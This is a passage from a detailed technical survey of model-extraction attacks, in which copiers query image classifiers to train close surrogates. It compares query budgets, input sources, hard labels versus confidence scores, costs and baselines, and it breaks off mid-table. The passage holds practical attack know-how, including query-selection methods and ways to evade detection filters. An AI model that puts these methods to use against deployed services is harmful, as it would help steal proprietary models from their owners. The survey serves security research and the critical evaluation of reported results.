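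In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied models without knowing their architecture, their training data or even what their classes meant, but received a probability for every class. The target models sorted general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and medical images of eyes. They found that querying a target with random photographs from a different source than its training data was enough to train a surrogate that performed well, even when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. Learning which kinds of photograph to send during the attack reduced the number of queries needed in some settings.

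Their stated aim was for the surrogate to do well on the target's task, which is accuracy rather than fidelity. According to the 2021 survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, they reported each accuracy both as a percentage and as a multiple of the target's. The multiple is relative accuracy, so a surrogate at "0.9×" of a target that is right 60 percent of the time is right only 54 percent of the time.

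*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) tested the method again, using ImageNet photographs as queries and the target model's full output probabilities as answers. According to the survey, the surrogates performed well when their architecture differed from the target's, as long as both models started from pre-trained networks.

### Choosing a small number of queries

Millions of queries are expensive and easy to notice. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) limited the copier to between 10,000 and 30,000 queries, again with ImageNet photographs and hard labels. It uses a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled.

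The copier starts by sending a random batch of photographs and training a surrogate on the answers. The copier then runs this surrogate on the unsent photographs, which requires no queries, and uses its predictions to choose the next batch. One rule picks photographs whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of photographs already sent. Another picks photographs that a tiny alteration would push across the surrogate's decision boundary, where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong about the target. After each batch, the copier trains a new surrogate on all the answers so far.

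Pal and colleagues measured fidelity, which they call agreement, on the test split of the target's dataset. With 30,000 queries and the best of their selection rules, agreement was 98.18 percent for handwritten digits (MNIST), 86.71 percent for German traffic signs and 78.36 percent for CIFAR-10. An earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also reports 83.38 percent for Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing. Agreement passed 90 percent only for the digits, even though the target and surrogate had the same architecture.

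The abstract of the earlier version reports an average improvement of 4.70 times over random noise on the image tasks. Noise is a very weak comparison because the target assigns almost all of it to a few labels. The CIFAR-10 target labeled most of it "frog", and a surrogate trained on 100,000 such labels agreed with the target on 10.6 percent of the test images. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gave the same answer would do about as well.

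### Copying with generated inputs

A copier without suitable photographs can generate images instead. *MAZE* (2020) and *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) train a generator and the surrogate together. The generator produces images on which the surrogate's and target's outputs differ, and the surrogate learns to match the target's outputs on them. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to produce new images on which the outputs still differ, so the queries keep covering what the surrogate has not yet learned.

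To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how the target's output changes when an image changes slightly. The copier estimates this from pairs of nearly identical queries, as in the attacks that recover weights directly. An image can change in thousands of directions, and the generator needs new estimates throughout training, so the number of queries grows quickly. *MisGUIDE* (2024) puts the number at about 20 million for both methods and notes that they also need the target's probabilities. At the earlier price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 20 million would cost $10,000.

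Surrogates made with a variant called MAZE-PD reached 0.97 to 1.0 times the target's accuracy with 2 to 24 times fewer queries. Unlike data-free attacks, this variant uses some data, in what the paper calls the partial-data setting, to make the generated images resemble the target's own.

A later method, DFMS-HL, works with hard labels. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) described it as the best data-free method at the time, but noted that it is not strictly data-free either, because it relies on a prepared set of images showing random shapes on coloured backgrounds. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes a more recent hard-label method that generates examples near the decision boundary and reuses them to save queries.

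### Copying with the target's own training images

Jagielski and colleagues used much better inputs in their experiments on small images. They gave the copier the target's entire training set, without the labels, to find out how few queries a copier needs when unlabelled images are plentiful.

MixMatch is a semi-supervised method, meaning that it learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. The copier sends some images to the target and trains the surrogate on the answers. The surrogate predicts labels for the remaining images and trains on those predictions too, so each answer from the target also helps it label images that the copier never sent. Other parts of the method alter the images and discourage overfitting.

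The CIFAR-10 surrogate described earlier reached 93.29 percent accuracy and 93.99 percent fidelity using MixMatch and 4,000 queries. Training on the same 4,000 answers without unlabelled images gave 86.51 percent accuracy and 87.37 percent fidelity. MixMatch with just 250 queries did slightly better than that, with 87.98 percent accuracy and 88.79 percent fidelity.

The surrogate matched the target even more closely on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The target was 97.36 percent accurate, and 4,000 queries produced a surrogate with 97.07 percent accuracy and 97.61 percent fidelity. With 250 queries, accuracy was 95.82 percent and fidelity was 96.38 percent.

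The copier needed few queries because it already had nearly everything else used to train the target. The target was trained on 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the copier had the same images and queried the target for labels for 4,000 of them. Someone with those images could also have labelled 4,000 by hand, at modest expense, and then applied MixMatch. The table of CIFAR-10 and SVHN results does not include this comparison, so it does not show how much the copier gained by querying the target instead.

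The same paper includes a much larger experiment that does have this comparison. Its target was a 193-million-parameter model trained on a billion Instagram images that the copier could not obtain. The task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The copier queried the target with the 1.3 million ImageNet training images and received confidence scores.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the main image results from Correia-Silva, Pal, Jagielski and their colleagues. A dash marks a figure missing from the paper's own results table. "Not stated" means the paper does not make clear whether target and surrogate had the same architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues classify Jagielski's experiments this way.

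| Task | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Relative accuracy | Fidelity | Queries | Source of inputs | Output | Target's architecture known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions, Correia-Silva and colleagues | 88.7% | 83.0% | 93.7% | — | 3.4 million | Other public photographs | Hard label | Yes |
| Nine kinds of object, Correia-Silva and colleagues | 95.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% | — | 3.4 million | Other public photographs | Hard label | Yes |
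| Pedestrian crossings, Correia-Silva and colleagues | 95.8% | 95.0% | 99.2% | — | 3.4 million | Other public photographs | Hard label | Yes |
| MNIST digits, Pal and colleagues | — | — | — | 98.18% | 30,000 | Other public photographs | Hard label | Yes |
| Fashion-MNIST, Pal and colleagues | — | — | — | 83.38% | 30,000 | Other public photographs | Hard label | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues | — | — | — | 78.36% | 30,000 | Other public photographs | Hard label | Yes |
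| Traffic signs, Pal and colleagues | — | — | — | 86.71% | 30,000 | Other public photographs | Hard label | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues | 95.75% | 93.29% | 97.4% | 93.99% | 4,000 | Target's training images, unlabelled | Confidence scores | Not stated |
| SVHN, Jagielski and colleagues | 97.36% | 97.07% | 99.7% | 97.61% | 4,000 | Target's training images, unlabelled | Confidence scores | Not stated |
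| ImageNet, top-5, Jagielski and colleagues | 97.2% | 94.26% | 97.0% | 96.24% | 1.3 million | ImageNet training images | Confidence scores | Not stated |

Three of the rows concern CIFAR-10, including the one for nine kinds of object, which uses that dataset with one class removed. Pal and colleagues report 78 percent, while the other two report well above 90. The choice of measure could explain part of the difference, but not all of it. The object row gives relative accuracy, while the other two rows give fidelity, alone or alongside relative accuracy. Even if the two object classifiers had never both been wrong on the same image, their fidelity would still have been 89.3 percent.

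The remaining difference comes from how the experiments were set up. Correia-Silva's copier sent over a hundred times as many queries as Pal's and began with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, while Pal's surrogates started from random weights. Jagielski's copier sent the fewest queries of the three but had the target's own training images and its confidence scores. Because so many conditions differed at once, these rows cannot show how much each one mattered.

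None of the results supports a general rule that surrogates reach 90 percent. Readers can't check a figure of "90 percent" quoted without a paper, a task and a measure, since it could refer to relative accuracy on facial expressions, agreement on handwritten digits, or fidelity on CIFAR-10 when the copier has the training images.

In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) copied small networks that classified shopping records, location data and hospital records. They received only hard labels and generated most of their queries by altering a small set of starting records. The abstract reports accuracy within 1 percent of the target's, but this figure is for membership inference, which means guessing which records were in the training data. These guesses were about as accurate on the surrogate as on the target.

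The targets in that experiment were deliberately overfitted, and were almost perfect on their training data but right on only 54 to 66 percent of test records. The location classifier was right 59.84 percent of the time, so a surrogate with the same accuracy could agree with it on anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of the test records.

### What the copier could have achieved without queries

The ImageNet experiment shows why a high score can be weak evidence that a copier took much from the target. Jagielski and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. The surrogate reached 94.26 percent and the target 97.2 percent, so the surrogate's relative accuracy was 97 percent.

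They then trained the same network on the same images, using ImageNet's public labels in place of the target's answers. This no-query baseline reached 93.70 percent accuracy, or 96.4 percent of the target's. The 1.3 million queries added 0.56 percentage points. A copier could therefore have reported "96 percent of the original's accuracy" without ever querying the service.

The surrogate and the baseline had similar top-5 fidelity, at 96.24 and 95.11 percent. Most of the surrogate's agreement with the target came from both models having learned to recognise the same objects, not from anything the copier had learned about this particular target.

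A simple way to separate the two is to ask how much of the gap between baseline and target the queries closed. If the target's accuracy is a, the surrogate's is b and the baseline's is b₀, that share is

(b − b₀) / (a − b₀).

This ratio is zero if the queries added nothing and one if the surrogate caught up with the target. On ImageNet it is 0.56 / 3.5, or 16 percent.

Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained a baseline for each task on a smaller set of relevant images with their true labels. The baselines reached 82.5 percent accuracy for faces, 82.1 percent for objects and 92.8 percent for crossings, or 93.0, 86.2 and 96.9 percent of the target model's accuracy. Two of the three could therefore have supported a claim of more than 90 percent without any queries.

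The queries closed 8 percent of the gap for faces, 90 percent for objects and 73 percent for crossings. The evidence behind the much-quoted 93.7 percent for faces is thin, because the surrogate beat its baseline by half a percentage point after 3.4 million queries. The object result is much stronger, with a gain of nearly 12 points. It is also stronger than the result for crossings, where relative accuracy was higher but so was the baseline.

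These baselines differ from the surrogates in both their images and their labels. Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained models on the baseline's own images with the target's labels in place of the true ones, so that only the labels differed. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points for faces, 7.9 for objects and 2.1 for crossings. They suggest that copying the target's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more than having correct labels.

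A baseline is only informative if it gets the best training the copier could have managed alone. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with a tenth of the labels, or about 130,000, and tried adding a second task: the network also had to tell whether an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This needs no labels, so the network could practise it on all the images. The results for the larger of their two networks were:

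- no queries and no rotation task: 83.50 percent top-5 accuracy, 84.96 percent top-5 fidelity;
- queries only: 84.81 and 86.36 percent;
- rotation task only: 85.10 and 86.29 percent;
- queries and rotation task: 86.17 and 88.16 percent.

The rotation task alone improved accuracy more than the queries did, and it improved fidelity by almost as much. The queries added 1.07 points of accuracy over the baseline that also had the rotation task. Comparing the last result only with the first would overstate their contribution as 2.67 points.

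The relative accuracy also depends on the choice of top-5 scoring. The paper reports accuracies of 64.5 percent for its best surrogate and 62.5 percent for the matching baseline. These appear to be top-1 figures from this smaller experiment, counting only the model's first choice. The target's top-1 accuracy was 84.2 percent, so the surrogate's relative accuracy on that measure is about 77 percent, compared with 89 percent under top-5 scoring for what seems to be the same model.

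The right baseline also depends on what data the copier already has. Pal and colleagues assumed a copier with no images of the target's subject, who could not have trained a useful digit classifier without the target. But anyone who realised that the target classified digits could download the labelled MNIST dataset and train a classifier without any queries. If that classifier and the target were both 99 percent accurate, their agreement would be at least 98 percent, about the same as the copy achieved after 30,000 queries.

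Some copiers cannot train an equivalent of the ImageNet baseline, which uses 1.3 million published human labels. A company's specialised task may have no such collection, so a copier with only unlabelled images would have to pay people for labels or get them from the target. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 1.3 million labels would cost $650, probably far less than paying people to sort the same photographs into 1,000 classes. Querying the target may therefore save a copier a good deal of money even when the resulting model is hardly better than one trained on human labels.

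## Experiments that change one condition at a time

To find out which conditions a high figure depends on, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

Atli and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, their 2019 retest of Knockoff Nets. They first repeated the original method with 100,000 ImageNet photographs as queries. Their surrogates reached 92 to 97 percent of the target's accuracy on four tasks and 75 percent on a fifth, grading eye disease from photographs of retinas. When they made conditions harder for the copier, some of the four higher figures fell by more than a third.

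Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested many more combinations. Their three targets all classify CIFAR-10 photographs and return only hard labels:

- SimpleNet, a small network with about 5 million parameters and 91.76 percent accuracy;
- a ResNet-34, with about 21 million parameters and 93.61 percent accuracy;
- a second ResNet-34, which started from weights already trained on ImageNet and has 97.14 percent accuracy.

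The first two started from random weights, which is known as training from scratch. The third is pretrained.

The researchers trained 180 surrogates for each target, one for each combination of three surrogate networks, three sources of inputs, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 and four ways of choosing the queries. They measured fidelity on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### Similarity of the inputs to the training data

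The first source was the set of CIFAR-10 training images that the targets had learned from, without their labels. The second was CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. The third was a set of images that the researchers generated with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, from prompts such as "swan photo". The table gives the fidelity of pretrained ResNet-18 surrogates that used randomly chosen queries.

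| Source of inputs | Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 1,000 | 81.31% | 82.50% | 82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 10,000 | 89.95% | 91.01% | 92.31% |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 45,000 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 68.76% | 71.49% | 73.41% |
| CINIC-10 | 10,000 | 83.23% | 84.69% | 86.38% |
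| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| Generated images | 1,000 | 65.86% | 66.32% | 67.10% |
| Generated images | 10,000 | 72.86% | 73.40% | 70.63% |
| Generated images | 45,000 | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |

Only six of the 27 figures reach 90 percent, and five of those come from copiers with the target's own training images. For every target, 1,000 training images produced a closer copy than 45,000 generated images did. A copier with CINIC-10 needed 45,000 queries to reach the fidelity that somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 of the target's training images would have given.

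The CINIC-10 figures may overstate how well a copier could do with only similar images. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of 270,000 images, made by adding shrunken ImageNet photographs to all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. A random sample of 45,000 would include about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, many of them from the target's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues do not say that they removed these. Depending on which part of CINIC-10 they used, the sample could also include some of the test images.

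In a 2023 experiment by Yan and colleagues, listed by Oliynyk and colleagues, the budget was kept at 8,000 hard-label queries. Fidelity was 59.90 percent with the target's training data and 32.20 percent with unrelated images. Earlier work had suggested that similarity hardly matters. In one of the Copycat CNN experiments, unrelated photographs produced an object classifier with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for photographs of the right subject. But when Oliynyk and colleagues compared the budgets, they found that the copier had sent 3.4 million unrelated photographs and only 269,000 relevant ones.

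Badly chosen images can make the attack fail. When Atli and colleagues queried their other four targets with retina photographs, the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 3.9 to 41.9 percent. Even when the queries were ImageNet photographs, a CIFAR-10 target classified few of them as deer or horses. The surrogate correctly classified 79 percent of horses, compared with the target's 96 percent, but it almost matched the target on cars.

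Unrelated images are also easier for a model's owner to notice. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to detect these images. For four of the five target models, it caught at least 93 percent of them and wrongly flagged at most 7 percent of ordinary queries. It did little better than guessing for the fifth, a classifier of everyday objects whose own images resemble ImageNet's. This kind of filter cannot catch a copier whose images look like those of other customers.

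### Whether queries provide more than labels

A copier that already has images like those the target was trained on may gain little from the target except labels for them. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that this is the usual situation in published attacks. They describe a copier by its data from the target's distribution, its unrelated data, and its rule for choosing queries. Earlier papers had changed all three at once.

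In experiments that controlled for this, data from the target's distribution mattered more than any other factor, including the rule for choosing queries. Adding unrelated data to it made little difference. A copier with only in-distribution data was using the target as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels for examples it already had. These experiments measured accuracy and gave the copier full confidence scores, so they do not show how much in-distribution data a copier needs for high fidelity.

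Shafran and colleagues illustrate the role of prior knowledge with a straight decision boundary in two dimensions. Only the part where the horizontal coordinate lies between 20 and 80 matters to the copier, but the copier doesn't know this. That part is the same in all three of their cases, which differ in how the boundary continues on either side. If the same line continues on both sides, two points are enough to determine it, wherever they lie. If the boundary follows a different line on each side, the copier needs at least six points, and if it follows two different lines on each side, at least ten.

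Their proposed test applies this idea to real classifiers by combining the target with a decoy model whose boundaries are different but about as hard to learn. The combined model returns the target's answer when the target's confidence is above a threshold, and the decoy's answer otherwise. Unrelated images mostly fall below the threshold, so they no longer reveal much about how the target classifies relevant ones. Running an attack against the target alone and then against the combined model shows how much of the attack's success depended on unrelated queries.

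Success against the combined model depended on how much in-distribution data the copier had, and only a larger query budget could make up for a lack of it. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input would fall in the useful region about once in 10 million tries for their CIFAR-10 models, and once in 10,000 for models of MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

The test is deliberately harsh, because an ordinary service has no decoy and its answers to unrelated photographs can be informative, as the Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets results show. An attack that scores poorly against the combined model could therefore still work on an ordinary service. The confidence rule is also imperfect, because a relevant image on which the original has low confidence gets a decoy answer too, which would make some of the original's mistakes harder to copy.

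The same paper compares the cost of querying a model with the cost of labelling images by hand. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at Amazon's price of four cents each would cost $2,400. The researchers treat collecting the images as free. A data-free attack with 20 million queries costs less than this only if each query costs less than $0.00012, about a quarter of the lowest price that Google once let model owners charge. An attacker with 3,000 images could pay up to $0.80 per query before spending more than $2,400, but could also have those images labelled by hand for $120.

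Shafran and colleagues conclude that the practical threat of copying is often exaggerated because the copier's costs are comparable to the owner's. This depends on how much the task's labels cost. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a frog, but when labels require a medical specialist, a copier who saves only on labels may still save most of the total cost.

### Hard labels and confidence scores

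Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. All those that compared confidence scores with hard labels found that scores produced better surrogates, but the size of the advantage varied a great deal. ActiveThief's fidelity on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries was 77.29 percent with scores and 64.23 percent with labels. InverseNet, a 2021 method, had almost the same result with scores, 77.80 percent, but lost only 2.4 points with labels.

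Atli and colleagues made the same comparison on five tasks, using ImageNet photographs as queries:

| Task | Classes | Surrogate accuracy with scores | Surrogate accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

The paper attributes the losses to the number of classes, since a full list of scores for 200 bird species contains far more information than the name of one species. This explanation fits the first two rows but not the rest. The traffic-sign surrogate lost less than a point with 43 classes, while the CIFAR-10 surrogate lost 17.5 points with ten. The paper nevertheless describes the loss on CIFAR-10 as low or zero.

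Four of the five accuracies obtained with scores are also lower than in the paper's first experiment, where the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 88.2 percent. In their table of results from earlier work, Oliynyk and colleagues listed that 88.2 percent next to the 53.6 percent obtained with labels. A reader of the table would conclude that hard labels had lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 35 points, twice the drop in the matched comparison.

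An attacker with good enough images can train a close surrogate without the target's confidence scores. All of the surrogates in *Attackers Can Do Better* learned from hard labels, and the best agreed with its target on 96.84 percent of the test images.

### Number of queries

That surrogate was a pretrained ResNet-34 copying the pretrained ResNet-34 target with CIFAR-10 training images. It disagreed with the target on 18.2 percent of the test set after 1,000 queries, 9.1 percent after 5,000, 7.3 percent after 10,000 and 3.2 percent after 45,000. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries therefore reduced disagreement more than going from 5,000 to 45,000.

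More queries did not always increase fidelity when the images were generated. A ResNet-18 copying the same target had a fidelity of 72.14 percent after 5,000 generated images and 69.16 percent after 20,000.

Choosing queries by active learning helped most at mid-sized query budgets. With generated images and a budget of 10,000 queries, it raised the fidelity of ResNet-18 surrogates by 3.3 to 5.2 points. With 1,000 queries, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.9. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the first surrogate, trained on a small random sample, is not yet good enough to pick out useful images.

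Data-free attacks use far more queries. In a comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, the two most accurate surrogates from data-free attacks that received hard labels scored 84.51 and 87.93 percent on CIFAR-10, each after 8 million queries. Their own surrogate, trained with active learning and 10,000 generated images, reached 78.51 percent. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, theirs would cost $5, compared with $4,000 for each of the other two. The developers of ES Attack, another data-free method, estimated that it would cost $360,000 on Amazon's service.

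Oliynyk and colleagues also call their attack data-free, but their attacker knew much more than is typical for such attacks. The attacker knew the ten classes and wrote prompts for them, including a list of bird types to make the pictures more varied. The attacker also used an image generator already trained on real photographs, whereas older methods use many of their queries to train one. The saving in queries is consistent with the results of Shafran and colleagues, whose attackers could also make up for fewer queries with knowledge of the target's data.

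### Architecture and pretraining

Most earlier papers that compared architectures concluded that the surrogate should be at least as complex as the target, but a few found that more complex surrogates did worse. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the surrogate's complexity should depend on the amount and variety of the copier's data. The next table shows the fidelity of their three kinds of surrogate when the queries were CIFAR-10 training images.

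| Surrogate | Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 1,000 | 50.39% | 51.01% | 48.16% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 1,000 | 81.31% | 82.50% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 1,000 | 80.01% | 78.74% | 81.79% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 45,000 | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 45,000 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
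| ResNet-34, pretrained | 45,000 | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |

A surrogate did not need the target's architecture to copy it closely. The closest copies of the SimpleNet target were ResNets, and the least faithful was another SimpleNet. The results for the two ResNets also support the argument about data, because the smaller one was more faithful with 1,000 queries and the larger one with 45,000. But most of these differences are only a point or two, and random variation between training runs could account for some of them.

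The gap between SimpleNet and the ResNets is much larger, at around 30 points after 1,000 queries. Pretraining probably explains most of it, since the ResNets could already recognise many objects before the copier sent any queries. But SimpleNet was the only surrogate without pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. A 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues found that attacks became much weaker without pretrained weights. In that study, however, the pretraining images overlapped with the target's training data, which gave the copier an additional advantage.

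The studies disagree about whether pretraining the target affects how well a surrogate can match it. Atli and colleagues' surrogates did much worse when the target was trained from scratch. Relative accuracy fell from 97 to 60 percent for traffic signs and from 93 to 73 percent for CIFAR-10. The paper lists mismatched architectures as a reason for failure, but these targets differed from the pretrained ones in starting weights and training method as well as architecture. Another test suggests that architecture mattered least. When the researchers copied the pretrained ResNet-34 targets with a pretrained VGG-16 instead of another ResNet-34, accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

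In the later experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, training from scratch gave a target no such protection. A pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with the from-scratch ResNet-34 on 93.50 percent of the test set, and with the small SimpleNet on 91.95 percent. The most likely reason for the contradiction is the choice of queries. Atli's copier sent ImageNet photographs, which a pretrained target has already learned to tell apart. A target trained only on traffic signs has not learned to do this, so its answers to such photographs may carry little information about how it classifies signs. Oliynyk's copiers sent images of the target's own ten classes.

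A surrogate trained from scratch can do badly against a pretrained target. After 45,000 generated images, SimpleNet surrogates agreed with each from-scratch target on 68 percent of the test set, but with the pretrained target on only 51 percent. Oliynyk and colleagues advise copiers to train the surrogate the same way the owner trained the target. Their results support this for pretrained targets, but pretrained surrogates also did better than the from-scratch surrogate against targets trained from scratch.

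### Correct answers and mistakes

With CIFAR-10 training images and 45,000 queries, surrogates that shared their target's architecture reached a fidelity of 90.61 percent for SimpleNet, 93.50 percent for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 96.84 percent for the pretrained ResNet-34. Fidelity was higher for more accurate targets. To find out why, Oliynyk and colleagues separated the images each target had classified correctly from those it had misclassified. The surrogates reproduced between 95 and 98 percent of the correct answers, but only 44, 21 and 51 percent of the mistakes for the three targets respectively.

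If a surrogate reproduces a share c of the target's correct answers and a share m of its mistakes, and the target's accuracy is a, then

F = ac + (1 − a)m.

When c is 0.98 and m is 0.4, each extra percentage point of target accuracy adds about 0.6 points of fidelity, because one more image in every hundred moves from the group that is hard to copy to the group that is easy to copy.

Fidelity tends to stay below the target's accuracy, which Oliynyk and colleagues describe as a limit, but the formula allows higher values. One of their surrogates had a fidelity of 91.95 percent for a target that was 91.76 percent accurate. More accurate targets also do not always have more faithful surrogates. With 45,000 generated images, the weaker ResNet-18 surrogates were least faithful to the most accurate target. The effect of accuracy cannot be separated from that of pretraining, because the most accurate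 of the three targets was also the only pretrained one.

How the target was trained may also matter. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) reports that, on three image datasets, targets trained to resist adversarial examples could be easier to copy than ordinary ones when the copier sent few queries. The copies were also more resistant to adversarial examples than copies of ordinary targets.

The mistakes show most clearly what a high fidelity can hide. The from-scratch ResNet-34 target made 639 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Subtracting the published scores from one another shows what pretrained ResNet-34 surrogates did on those images after 45,000 queries:

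| Source of inputs | Fidelity | Same mistake | Right answer | Different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 93.50% | 135 | 452 | 52 |
| CINIC-10 | 90.26% | 270 | 259 | 110 |
| Generated images | 77.44% | 250 | 223 | 166 |

The surrogate with the highest fidelity reproduced the fewest of the target's mistakes. It corrected most of them, and its accuracy was 96.67 percent, three points above the target's. A likely explanation is that the target's answers contained few mistakes to learn from, because the queries were its own training images. A network usually labels those almost perfectly.

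The results for smaller budgets fit this explanation. As the budget grew from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, the share of the target's mistakes that the surrogate reproduced fell from 32 to 21 percent with CIFAR-10 training images, but rose from 33 to 42 percent with CINIC-10 and from 32 to 39 percent with generated images. A poor surrogate will repeat some mistakes by coincidence, but these surrogates became more accurate, so coincidence should have become less common. Test images hidden in CINIC-10 could explain the rise with that dataset, but not the rise with generated images.

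A thief would choose the surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 images, which makes 333 errors, compared with 985 for the CINIC-10 surrogate. The choice is harder for an attacker or auditor looking for the target's weaknesses. The CINIC-10 surrogate shares 270 errors with the target, twice as many as the CIFAR-10 surrogate's 135, but it also makes 715 errors that the target does not, compared with 198.

High fidelity on photographs did not ensure that adversarial examples transferred to the target. When Oliynyk and colleagues altered images just enough to fool their surrogates, between 0 and 16 percent of the altered images also fooled the target. They suspect that the alterations were too small.

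### The copier's own estimate

All these fidelity figures come from CIFAR-10's official test images. A real copier may have nothing like them and would have to test the surrogate on images set aside from its own collection. Oliynyk and colleagues calculated both scores. For the pretrained target and a ResNet-18 surrogate with 45,000 queries, they were:

| Source of inputs | Fidelity on the copier's own images | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images |
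|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 83.48% | 91.76% |
| Generated images | 97.50% | 74.00% |

The copier using generated images would think its surrogate was nearly perfect, even though it disagreed with the target on a quarter of the test set. The copier using CINIC-10 would have a much better surrogate but would underestimate how closely it matched the target. If each reported only its own estimate, the worse surrogate would look better by 14 points.

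Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the data, and say that copiers with simpler data than the owner's overestimate their success. They infer that the generated images are simpler because surrogates score higher on them, so the rule is partly circular. For CINIC-10 there is independent support, since Darlow and colleagues describe its images as noisier and less neatly cropped than CIFAR-10's.

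The copier may not be able to tell whether the surrogate is improving by measuring fidelity on its own images. As the number of generated images increased from 5,000 to 20,000, fidelity on those images rose from 96.46 to 97.10 percent, while fidelity on the real test images fell by 3 points.

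## Repeated training: why trained copies stop short and differ from one another

A network usually starts from random weights and sees its examples in a random order, so two surrogates trained on the same answers end up with different weights and often give different outputs. Researchers test how much this randomness limits a copier by retraining on the same data.

### Training twice on the same data

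Using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues had a target model label a set of images and trained surrogates on the labels, repeating each training run ten times. Some surrogates started from the target's initial weights, some saw the examples in the same order as the target had, some did both, and some did neither. The table shows how often the models agreed.

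| What the training runs shared | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and order of examples | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Order of examples only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

In the first row, the only remaining source of randomness is the graphics processor. It adds many numbers in parallel and rounds each intermediate sum, so the total can change slightly when the order of addition changes. Training magnifies these differences over thousands of steps, and here they made models disagree on 6.3 percent of the test images. A copier who knew the target's random choices would therefore have gained only 0.3 percentage points on ordinary images. Sharing one random choice gave slightly lower agreement than sharing neither, so a difference of this size is probably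 noise.

The models agreed on 93 percent of the original test images but only 67 percent of the adversarial examples, which were test images that the researchers had altered by up to 25 of 255 brightness levels per pixel to fool the target. The lower figure would matter more to someone who wants a surrogate for planning attacks. Among ordinary test images, the models agreed most on those that were typical of their class.

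Accuracy was about 90 percent. Two models that are each right on 90 percent of the images and agree on 93.4 percent must give the same wrong answer on 3.4 to 6.7 percent. Each therefore shares between a third and two thirds of its mistakes with the other, although neither learned from the other.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even a copier with the target's exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4 percent. That limit applies to one training procedure on one small task, and other tasks have different limits. In the same paper, surrogates exceeded 93.4 percent on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Agreement between retrained models is still useful for judging a surrogate's fidelity, provided both are measured on the same task.

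### Surrogates that could match their target but don't

Random variation explains why two training runs differ, but not why a surrogate trained specifically to match a target still falls short. Much of the evidence on this shortfall comes from distillation research, where the target is called the teacher and the surrogate the student.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained surrogates on the target's probabilities for every class, without true labels. Many of the surrogates had the same architecture as the target, so they could have matched it exactly with the same weights.

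They began with an easy case, in which the target was a small digit classifier. They trained it on only 200 images, so it was only about 85 percent accurate. The surrogate learned from the target's answers to 60,000 digits and up to 697,932 other images of handwritten characters, and it agreed with the target on more than 99 percent of the test images. It must therefore have reproduced over nine tenths of the target's mistakes, so a target's low accuracy does not by itself prevent a close copy.

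Harder tasks gave lower figures. Some of the targets in the next table are ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. IMDB is a set of film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Task | Target | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
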